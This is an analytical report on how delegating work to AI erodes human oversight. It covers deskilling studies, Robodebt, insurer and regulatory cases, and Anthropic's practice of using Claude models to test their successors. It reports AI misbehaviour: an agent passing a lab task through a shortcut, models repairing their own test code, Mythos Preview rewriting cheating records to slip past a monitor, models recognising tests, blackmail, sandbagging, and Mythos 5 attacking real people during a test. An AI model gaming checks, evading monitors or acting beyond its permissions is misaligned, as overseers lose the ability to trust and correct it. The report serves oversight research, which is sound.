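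The longest one in a thousand stretches of unattended work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks people were giving existing models more of the freedom they could already handle. If this is right, delegation can keep growing for a while even if the models don't improve. Anthropic later reported that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week.

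Between August and December 2025, the number of times Anthropic's staff stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The better results suggest that the extra trust was deserved, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

### From doing the work to supervising it

The best account of how jobs outside programming are changing comes from interviews. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on a study by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing from 2023 to 2025. Where these companies introduced generative AI, employees spent less time doing tasks and more time checking the software's work. Doctors edited replies to patients drafted by AI, and staff at an investment firm corrected its draft proposals to clients.

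Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Some tools were meant to let novices do expert work, while others needed as much expertise as before. Companies used the same technology so differently that the researchers attributed the outcome largely to employers' decisions. This counts against any version of the threat model in which the technology alone determines what people lose. However, many interviewees were managers, who may not know which skills their staff no longer practise. The companies were also mostly large leaders in their industries, and Google helped pay for the research.

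Some of what they describe fits the threat model better than the overall result does. One common use addresses what they call the "cafeteria problem". Employees writing a proposal or an application for drug approval used to track down colleagues in other departments and ask for their views. The software now uses old documents to predict what those colleagues would say. This saves time, but colleagues can't raise new objections if nobody asks them. One financial company was worried that its teams were collaborating less.

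Choices about the tools also shifted to suppliers. Many companies first built their own AI tools and later bought them instead, which gave them less reason to develop their own expertise. In other cases, suppliers added AI features to software that a company already used, and neither the company nor its employees had any choice about adopting them. To get rid of the features, the company would have to replace the whole product.

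In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* compared the MIT study with the argument of Kulveit's group and rightly called the workplace evidence narrower. The same article describes a position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may pay less attention each time, and that prolonged automation may weaken the skills they need to supervise it.

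In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a person supervising an AI system can step in effectively only if they know enough about it, can see enough of what it is doing, and have enough control over it. They think companies tend to provide a pause button and neglect the rest.

Their evidence comes from a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results across the group. The agent used data from only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent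 had reached its answer.

Reconstructing an agent's work can take far longer than checking its answer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Few people would read that much to check the names of two cities, and a councillor would have even less reason to read that much for each of several hundred contracts.

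Evidence from one laboratory cannot show how often such errors occur, and the scientists there were looking for them, unlike most office workers. Passi and Singh add that a very reliable agent may be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people stop expecting mistakes. They borrow Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A committee that formally picks every winner could easily end up in this position.

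### Doctors after a few months with AI

If supervision depends on skill, it matters whether people keep their skill while a machine helps them. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

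At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, according to The Hospitalist, the centres decided at random which colonoscopies to do with AI. The researchers compared the examinations that doctors did unaided after getting used to the AI with unaided examinations from the three months before it was introduced.

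The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4 percent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients.

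The random assignment doesn't cover the most important comparison, which is between two periods. Patients, seasons and workloads may all have changed between them. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. He pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and doctors miss more when they are tired.

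Another figure from the Polish study supports his caution. In the second period, examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, more than the doctors found unaided in the same months but fewer than they had found unaided before they had AI. Either they had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else had lowered the rate for everybody. The fall was also steeper in centres that had started with higher rates. This surprised Budzyń's team, but it would be expected if some of those centres had started with a few unusually good months.

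Training with AI may affect doctors' skills differently from relying on it later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with such software later did better colonoscopies on their own. They studied only six doctors and used old records, so their result is no firmer than the Polish one. Neither study shows whether a doctor who has lost some skill regains it after a few months without AI, so they leave open whether the loss is reversible.

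### Robodebt and the check that officials dropped

Three cases from government and insurance show what can happen when an institution builds its decisions around a system's output. The best documented is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and used simple arithmetic, not AI. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, held public hearings, took evidence from ministers and officials, and reported in July 2023.

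Australians on welfare benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had only yearly figures. The scheme spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any difference from what a person had reported as a possible debt. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while she drew benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden earnings in the 13 fortnights when she drew benefits.

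Officials had matched such records before, but staff would check mismatches and could ask the employer for pay records. The scheme dropped this step. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and the first letters left out the helpline number. Recipients could still dispute a debt, but doing so became much harder (foreclosure by cost).

Ministers and senior officials chose to measure the scheme by the money it saved. The commission found that the government had expected savings of about A$4.7 billion. Forecasts that large made the scheme hard to question from inside. The scheme saved about A$400 million and cost more than twice that to run and unwind. The commission also found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and that the proposal sent to cabinet did not mention this advice.

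Appeals did little to stop the scheme at first. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled against averaged debts in individual cases. The department accepted these losses without appealing to a court, and each affected only one debt. Because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, other recipients could not rely on them. This changed in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought over her own debt. It stopped raising debts from averages alone and later agreed to repay the money. In 2021, a judge approving a class action settlement said the unlawful debts totalled at least A$1.76 billion and had been raised against about 433,000 people.

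In those findings, a court and a commission attributed the cause to management. People chose the averaging, removed the check, and continued after lawyers and tribunal members had told them it was wrong. The software divided correctly, so a more capable system with the same instructions would have produced the same debts.

### A predicted length of stay

The central claims in the American case are still allegations. naviHealth, owned by the health insurer UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days an older patient would need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued in a federal court in Minnesota. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that the insurer relied on the tool to cut off payment and overrode patients' own doctors.

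On the same day, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the medical news outlet STAT that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the tool's prediction, and later within 1 percent. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. The reporters relied on internal documents and former employees. According to the complaint, the company disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the prediction. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage and says it is a guide to the care a patient may need.

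If the allegations are true, the employees formally made the decision but lost the option of approving a longer stay, because managers set a target based on the tool's predictions. Such a target would also have made the tool's errors harder to detect and correct. When staff keep actual stays within 1 percent of the predicted ones, the predictions will look accurate to anyone who later compares the two, even if patients went home too early.

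The complaint also says that patients won more than 90 percent of the denials they appealed, and treats this as the tool's error rate. But it also says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, and those who do may well have the strongest cases. The health research organisation KFF found that across all insurers in the same public programme, patients appealed about a tenth of refused requests in 2022, and most of these appeals succeeded. Both success rates suggest that many patients who accepted a refusal would have won on appeal, but neither shows how many.

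A US Senate subcommittee obtained internal documents from UnitedHealth's insurance arm. In October 2024, the subcommittee's majority staff reported that the insurer had refused 10.9 percent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The increase does not prove that nH Predict was the cause, since the company changed other procedures in those years. The staff also found that a working group at the insurer had explored using AI to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed, which would let the insurer identify refusals that patients would not challenge.

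Successful appeals reversed the decision for individual patients. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contract with them. At that stage a court assumes the facts in a complaint are true, so the ruling doesn't settle whether they are. If they are, the fault lies mainly with a management rule that turned an estimate into a limit. The same tool could have been used to give families a rough idea of what to expect, with little harm.

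### A list of regulations to remove

The third case began with a target for cutting federal regulations. In July 2025, the *Washington Post* reported on slides from DOGE, the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk had led in the first months of President Trump's second term. According to the slides, an AI tool would review about 200,000 federal regulations and could identify some 100,000 to remove because no law required them. The housing department had already used it to reach decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, or more than 100 every working day.

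*Wired* had described similar work in the same department that April. Staff received a spreadsheet of about a thousand places where an AI tool had flagged the department as going beyond the law, with suggested new wording. They had to justify each objection but not each agreement, so a busy lawyer had a reason to accept doubtful entries. One housing employee told the *Post* that the tool had misread the law in several places and had marked sound regulations as unlawful. That is one person's account, and nobody has published an audit of the list.

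Political appointees chose the number of regulations removed as the measure, so a rule about forms counts as much as one about lead paint. The target share of rules to remove was also set before the analysis, so a tool that found only a tenth of them unnecessary would have looked like a failure, however accurate it was. If the list turned out to be badly wrong, much of the fault would lie with the people who set that share.

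A regulation on the list remains in force until an agency repeals it, so the slides record only a plan. A White House spokesman told the *Post* that no single plan had been approved, and by November 2025 the head of the federal personnel office had said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed repeal and respond to public comments, but in April 2025 President Trump told them to skip this step, where the law allowed it, for regulations they considered unlawful. A tool that labels a rule unlawful can therefore influence whether the public can comment before the rule is repealed.

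Anyone harmed by a repeal can still sue, and a court can restore the rule. But courts consider repeals one at a time, and no single lawsuit would be about whether half of all federal regulations should be repealed.

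## How AI developers test models with the help of the same models

Councils, insurers and government departments that use AI rarely test it thoroughly themselves, so they depend on the tests its developer ran. Developers now use AI for much of this testing, including earlier models from the same family and sometimes the model they are testing. Much of what outsiders know about the practice comes from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model describing its tests and results.

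### From saved versions to a release decision

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes the main steps in testing the model. During training, staff save versions of the model, called snapshots, and test several of them. Some lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so testers can see what it could do if it never refused. Different snapshots do best on different dangerous skills, so Anthropic considers all their scores.

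At Anthropic, specialist teams test a model for skills in areas such as biology, cyberattacks and AI research, then write a report, which another team criticises. The Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then decide which level of safeguards the model needs. The company also assesses alignment, which is roughly whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Staff do this by reviewing training records, studying how people use the model in trials, and searching for bad behaviour in simulated situations. Outside groups run some further tests.

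AI now takes part in most of this work, as examples from the assessments of Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 4.8 show.

| Step | What AI did | Model under test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing and running test cases | Two other Claude models probed the new one for bad behaviour in about 2,600 sessions | Opus 4.8 |
| Grading | A model scored these sessions, and Opus 4.7 scored how well its successor followed Anthropic's written principles | Opus 4.8 |
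| Repairing test code | The model debugged the software for its own tests | Opus 4.6 |
| Reviewing training records | Opus 4.7 summarised them so that staff could look for worrying behaviour | Opus 4.8 |
| Checking the write-up | Claude Mythos Preview read staff discussions and a nearly final draft of the system card | Opus 4.8 |

People still make the final decision, but they can no longer rely on test scores as easily. Anthropic could have ruled out a dangerous level of skill in AI research if Opus 4.6 had scored low enough, but the model roughly reached the cutoff scores. The company relied instead on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

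The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about a newer model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, although he considers most of the decisions good. Such judgements are harder to game than a fixed score, but they give more influence to whoever summarises the data.

### Opus 4.6 and the code for its own tests

Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff had used the model to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". It warned that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". The company also said that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

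An ordinary repair to a test can change a model's score. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and ten of the other 40 crash and count as failures. An engineer asks the model to fix the problem, and it deletes those ten tasks, which raises its score from 60 to 67 percent. The new score is fairer if a faulty computer caused the crashes, but too high if the model's own answers did, and the engineer may not have time to find out which. On a test of dangerous skills, the more serious error would be a score that is too low, because a low score makes release easier.

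Anthropic thought the risk was not significant with Opus 4.6 because it believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

The second reason is partly circular, since some of the tests that found no evidence may have run on software the model had helped repair. Suppose 2 percent of models like this one had dangerous goals. If the tests caught 90 percent of them and never raised a false alarm, a pass would lower the chance that this model had dangerous goals to 0.2 percent. If such a model could weaken the tests until they caught only 45 percent, a pass would lower that chance only to 1.1 percent. The circularity is only partial because Anthropic also had evidence from trial use, training records and outside testers.

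Neither reason applies to a bad repair made without a hidden goal. Whatever their cause, some flaws in tests are found only after publication. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a secret side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published results suggested. METR then worried slightly less about that skill but expected slightly more undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. After the release, Anthropic improved its software for detecting cheating and found 14 more improper solutions in two versions of a web search test. The scores on both versions fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

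The disclosure and Anthropic's later system cards and risk reports show that the company is exposed to metric capture, but not that metric capture has happened.

### The practice since then

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to review the company's assessment of Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview judged the draft mostly accurate but pointed out gaps, including the lack of any test for whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. This review made the assessment look weaker, the opposite of what one would expect from a captured judge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a separate section for Claude's review of the risk assessment.

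The amount of test material makes it hard to review without AI. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search for such cases used an AI agent and covered about 141,000 transcripts. The agent missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed this while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among the ones it had missed.

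Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per flagged transcript, this review would have taken one full-time employee more than 70 years. People could still have checked a random sample. The earlier omission was discovered only because an outsider was going to see the records.

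Other developers also use AI to look for misbehaviour. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and "auditing agents" that look for bad behaviour. AISI calls it typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another.

Outside testers can correct a developer's mistakes, but they often start from the developer's own measurements. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) followed the same procedure for Mythos 5.2 and, as before,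 disclosed it in a note on its independence. (Laws that require independent audits may change such arrangements.)

### When a test becomes a target

In 2025, a critic of the Claude Opus 4 system card argued that Anthropic's procedure made passing the tests almost meaningless. Staff ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model, used the results to guide training, and seemed to stop once a version passed most of them. Any released version would then have passed, whether or not it was well aligned. It might have learned to behave well only in the situations the tests covered, or recognised the tests and behaved well until its release.

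Suppose a model with a serious flaw has a 20 percent chance of passing a test by luck. Each time it fails, staff adjust the training without removing the flaw, then test again. If the tries are independent, the chance that a flawed version passes within five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

Anthropic staff who had worked on the assessment replied that it was not a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release). One wrote that Opus 4 was not aligned well enough for a safety case to rest mainly on alignment, and that the better argument was that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

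They also disputed the critic's account of the procedure. Much of the assessment was an open-ended search for situations in which the model behaved badly, so the model had no fixed set of questions to learn. When they found that the model sometimes resorted to blackmail, they mostly left the behaviour alone because they did not understand its cause. Training the model on near-copies of the test would have been too narrow a fix. But they accepted that training a model until their best searches found nothing would raise the same problem at a higher level. Another member of the team said that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up in at least one earlier snapshot.

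These replies are a good answer to anyone who treated the system card as proof of safety. They are less helpful for later models, because an argument based on a model's lack of ability gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a stricter separation, intended to prevent what the company calls "Goodharting". When staff find a problem, they build a small test that reproduces it and use this test to compare possible fixes. The training material for the fix comes from a different source. Staff do not use the original audits and monitors in either step, much as a teacher would not use the final exam for practice.

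The separation is incomplete because audit and monitoring results still influence what staff decide to fix. A technical error also gave the software that assigns rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes, a problem similar to the accident at Google. Anthropic does not know how much this affected the model's reasoning. It rates the overall risk of Goodharting as low.

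The critic is still partly right, because the most worrying early behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared when employees used it for complicated work, not in the prepared tests. A model has fewer chances to learn the questions in trial use than in prepared tests, but by then people are already relying on the system.

### Graders from the same family

A critique of the Opus 4.8 card concerns the use of Opus 4.7 as a judge. Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training records and graded some of its behaviour, and a variant of Opus 4.7 helped to question it. The two models come from the same company and had similar training, so if they agree, it may be only because they make the same mistakes.

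If two graders each miss 20 percent of subtle faults, both will miss 4 percent of them when their errors are independent, but 20 percent when they have identical blind spots. In the second case, a developer's report that the graders often agreed does not mean that they missed fewer faults.

Anthropic acknowledged in the card that the grades might reflect Opus 4.7's biases. It tested whether the grader gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's and concluded that this favouritism did not explain much of the results. The critic replied that the test detects only favouritism towards a name, not errors that the grader and the model share. The critic also noted that independent tests of Opus 4.8 by AISI and the company Andon Labs reduce the problem, but that they covered fewer scenarios than Anthropic's.

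Anthropic's tests of its training monitor show some of what an AI judge can miss. The monitor caught about 90 percent of the kinds of reward hacking the company tried. One kind it did not reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. Staff then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of cheating so that the monitor would be less likely to notice. When Mythos Preview had one attempt at each record, the monitor still rated every cheat high enough for staff to treat it as a severe issue. When it could read the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40 percent of the cheats fell below that level.

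Anthropic considers the second set-up unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor. The exercise is also a good argument for using AI in testing, since Mythos Preview found weaknesses that people might have missed. But to find shared blind spots, a developer could have people, or another company's model, regrade a random sample and count the faults that only the new graders noticed.

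### Models that suspect a test

A model can also influence a measurement by behaving better whenever it recognises a test, without touching the code or persuading a grader. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". When AISI asked Opus 4.8 to tell test records from records of real use, the model was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Opus 4.7. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

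The more often a model suspects it is being tested, the less evidence testers have about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Suppose a model suspected a test in all but 20 of 500 runs. If it misbehaved in 5 percent of the cases where it suspected nothing, and never otherwise, testers would have about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no misbehaviour. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, however, and if the model were suspicious just as often in ordinary use, its test results might still be a fair guide.

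Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether that awareness shaped a real choice. The judge found that it did in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

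An experiment on Opus 4.8 shows why it is hard to estimate how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to this awareness, the model became moderately more willing to help with misuse, to deceive without being asked to, and to leave out important facts. As a check, they also suppressed signals that should have had no meaning. Suppressing one of these reduced the model's remarks about being tested roughly as much as suppressing the test-related signals did, so the intervention may simply have disturbed the model.

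The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could greater awareness of being evaluated.

Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise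 testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

### Influence on decisions inside organisations

Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes risk reports on what a misaligned model could do with the access it already has. The update for Mythos Preview considers a model that tampers with an organisation's systems or decision-making in ways that make serious harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. Anthropic assesses how likely the model is to attempt this, then how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. It expects the danger to be greater where models do important technical work with very little human oversight.

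The update examines six routes to harm. One is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse than it could across much safety research. No single weak result would stand out, so this route is the most similar to a series of sub-threshold acts. Others include hidden weaknesses in code and corrupted training data for future models. The earlier report on Opus 4.6 had two more routes: sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions in major governments. Anthropic excluded outside use from the Mythos Preview update because only a small group of customers had access to that model.

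METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report with access to passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It mostly agreed with Anthropic on government decisions but found significant problems in the reasoning. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

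Anthropic has since changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk as "low" instead of "very low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It kept the new rating three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

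These reports cover only part of the threat model. They concern severe harm, so a city that lost most of its road builders would not count. The Mythos Preview update includes unintended harmful side effects, but only if they come from actions that break Anthropic's principles for the model or are plainly undesirable, and it excludes honest mistakes. If Claude's proposals for new tests were usually good and busy staff gradually stopped thinking of their own, Anthropic would be choosing among tests its model had suggested. None of the six routes would cover that.

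## Safeguards in product design and working practice

A developer's risk report would not cover a shrinking supplier register, and the city cannot rerun the developer's tests. But the city decides who draws up the shortlist, which jobs its clerks still do themselves, and how it counts savings. Many of the safeguards proposed for these decisions are cheap, but few researchers have tested them on people at work.

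### Who draws up the list

The city's assistant both finds the firms and recommends among them. The architecture that de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz built to limit selection power separates these jobs:

1. A program with no goals, and no memory of earlier runs, generates a deliberately long list of candidates. The AI agent cannot influence it.
2. The agent scores every candidate and writes reasons, but it can't add or remove any.
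3. A second program drops candidates that break the rules and reins in extreme scores. It keeps candidates that no other matches or beats on every score, limits how many come from one category, and settles the final list partly by lottery.
4. A last check blocks the list unless every candidate comes with a reason for it, a reason against it, and certain required facts, such as its risks. It also shuffles the order.

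"No action" is a valid result. If the parts keep malfunctioning, the system stops until a person has looked at it.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested this on 15 simulated finance tasks, with an agent that tried to bias the selection. About 45 percent of its attempts succeeded with every safeguard on, and between 45 and 57 percent succeeded with one safeguard off at a time. The random ordering held up in every configuration. The paper's abstract compares the architecture favourably with conventional systems, but the paper reports no results for a system without any of these safeguards. The results therefore don't show how much the full set reduced the success rate.

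The paper's main claim, that the agent can no longer guarantee an outcome, is weaker than it sounds. One of the paper's measures is the chance that the most favoured candidate makes the final list, minus an equal share. With all safeguards on, this averaged 0.81, so the favourite made the list more than 81 percent of the time. The favourite may have been the best candidate, but the measure cannot show whether it was.

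At the normal settings, only about 1 percent of runs ended without a list, but two stricter settings blocked every run. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz did not measure the delay, and they acknowledge that they used a small, fixed pool of candidates, few runs and no human decision-makers.

They also did not test the most important safeguard here, generating the options outside the agent, because their design makes it impossible for the agent to drop a candidate. That is reasonable, but someone still has to maintain the pool of candidates. In the city, the independent program would draw from the register, which the assistant keeps. By December, the program would be producing a fair list from only the 16 firms left on the register.

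A cheaper version would reserve one of the three places on each shortlist for a firm drawn at random. If the assistant always filled the other two places with the same firms, each of the remaining 14 would have a 1 in 14 chance of being drawn for each contract, and about a 98 percent chance of appearing at least once in 50 contracts. Some lists would include a weak candidate, but the city could learn how much the assistant's selection adds. If councillors chose the randomly drawn firm a third of the time, the assistant's selection would be adding little.

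In the eBook experiment, order made little difference, while doubts about the alternatives seemed to make a large one. This suggests that requiring a reason against every firm addresses a bigger problem than changing the order does. But the assistant still writes the reasons, and it could give a trivial one against its favourite ("office is across town") and a serious one against the rival ("two late completions"). The last check in the Santander design compares claims with source data, so it would catch a false reason but not a trivial one. "None of these" is easy to add to a shortlist, but its value depends on what happens when the committee chooses it.

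Another way to weaken the list's influence is to have people record their own view before they see it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this, along with letting people choose whether to see the AI's answer at all. Recording a view first has better experimental support than most proposals. Deciding first was one of the designs that reduced overreliance in the experiment on healthier meals, though people disliked the most effective designs. It would also help a councillor on the committee notice missing firms, because she could check the list against three she had written down, as long as she still knows some names.

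### A record of closed options

A cumulative threshold needs a running count, so the city could keep a register of options closed since a fixed date. Each entry would give the reason, who or what closed the option, and what it would take to reopen it. Someone other than the assistant has to keep the register, which might take a clerk a few hours a month. For the count alone, it would be enough to compare the current supplier list with a printed copy of January's. There seem to be no trials of such registers with AI systems. A trial would be useful mainly for finding out whether anybody reads the entries.

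An option can be formally available but no longer usable. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that help to improve themselves, noting that restoring the software to an earlier state does not undo what happened outside it. The city could check by phoning three of the 24 dropped firms, chosen at random, and asking whether they would bid again. If half of the 24 could no longer do the work, there would be an 89 percent chance of reaching at least one of those firms in three calls.

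### Practice without the assistant

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in the rare cases that need the most skill. Mitchell and colleagues see the same danger in overseeing AI agents. They propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, take enforced breaks and share long periods of supervision. They did not test these proposals.

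Aviation has more experience with this problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions allow, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover from trouble. Stephen Casner and colleagues then tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they seldom practised, but they had more difficulty keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising failed instruments.

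If purchasing is similar, a clerk needs to practise judging which firm can do a job and what it ought to cost, and a day spent filling in the old forms won't give her that practice.

Suppose the city awards 200 contracts a year and its clerks handle one in ten from start to finish without the assistant. At ten extra hours each, those 20 contracts would add 200 hours of work, or about five weeks of one clerk's time. If the city picked them at random, it could also test the assistant by comparing savings in the two groups, using the same independent price estimates for both. The comparison would be rough, because if savings typically varied by ten percentage points from one contract to the next, a gap of less than about five points could easily be due to chance.

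It would still be better evidence than asking the clerks how they feel. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes tracking whether users keep the ability to do a task without the agent, and lists fewer independent attempts as one warning sign. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots check in with their users from time to time. These check-ins would be easy to build, but people who are happy with an assistant may not notice what they have lost.

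Employers can also test reviewers' attention by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. Airport security already does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. The city should plant omissions too, such as leaving the obvious firm off a shortlist, because people in the flight experiments were poor at noticing what the computer had not pointed out. Someone must then ensure that the false shortlist never leads to a real contract. Small tests also give imprecise results. A councillor who catches seven out of ten planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere between about 35 and 93 percent.

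Employers could also watch for subtler signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance, that a manager could reuse the data to judge performance, and that Goodhart's law applies. For example, a clerk who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the page open longer without reviewing it more carefully.

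They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and some of the cited evidence is users' own accounts of losing concentration.

The paper's argument about training is stronger. A tired reviewer quickly approves whatever reads smoothly. If a developer treats those approvals as signs of success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Such summaries make the next reviewer less careful, so approvals become a less reliable measure of success.

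### Measures out of the system's reach

The city can define success before it switches the assistant on. It might define savings as the difference between the price paid and an estimate by an engineer who has not seen the assistant's forecast, and also measure success by the condition of the road after two winters. The assistant should have no access to the file that holds the definition or the estimates, and only the council should be able to change them. Gong and colleagues recommend a similar separation for self-improving systems, in which whoever proposes a change should not approve it and no system should be able to alter the authority that approves changes to its own evaluator.

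However, fixed measures go out of date. A test written in January will miss a fault that first appears in June. The city can add new tests, as long as it keeps running the old ones to compare results over time.

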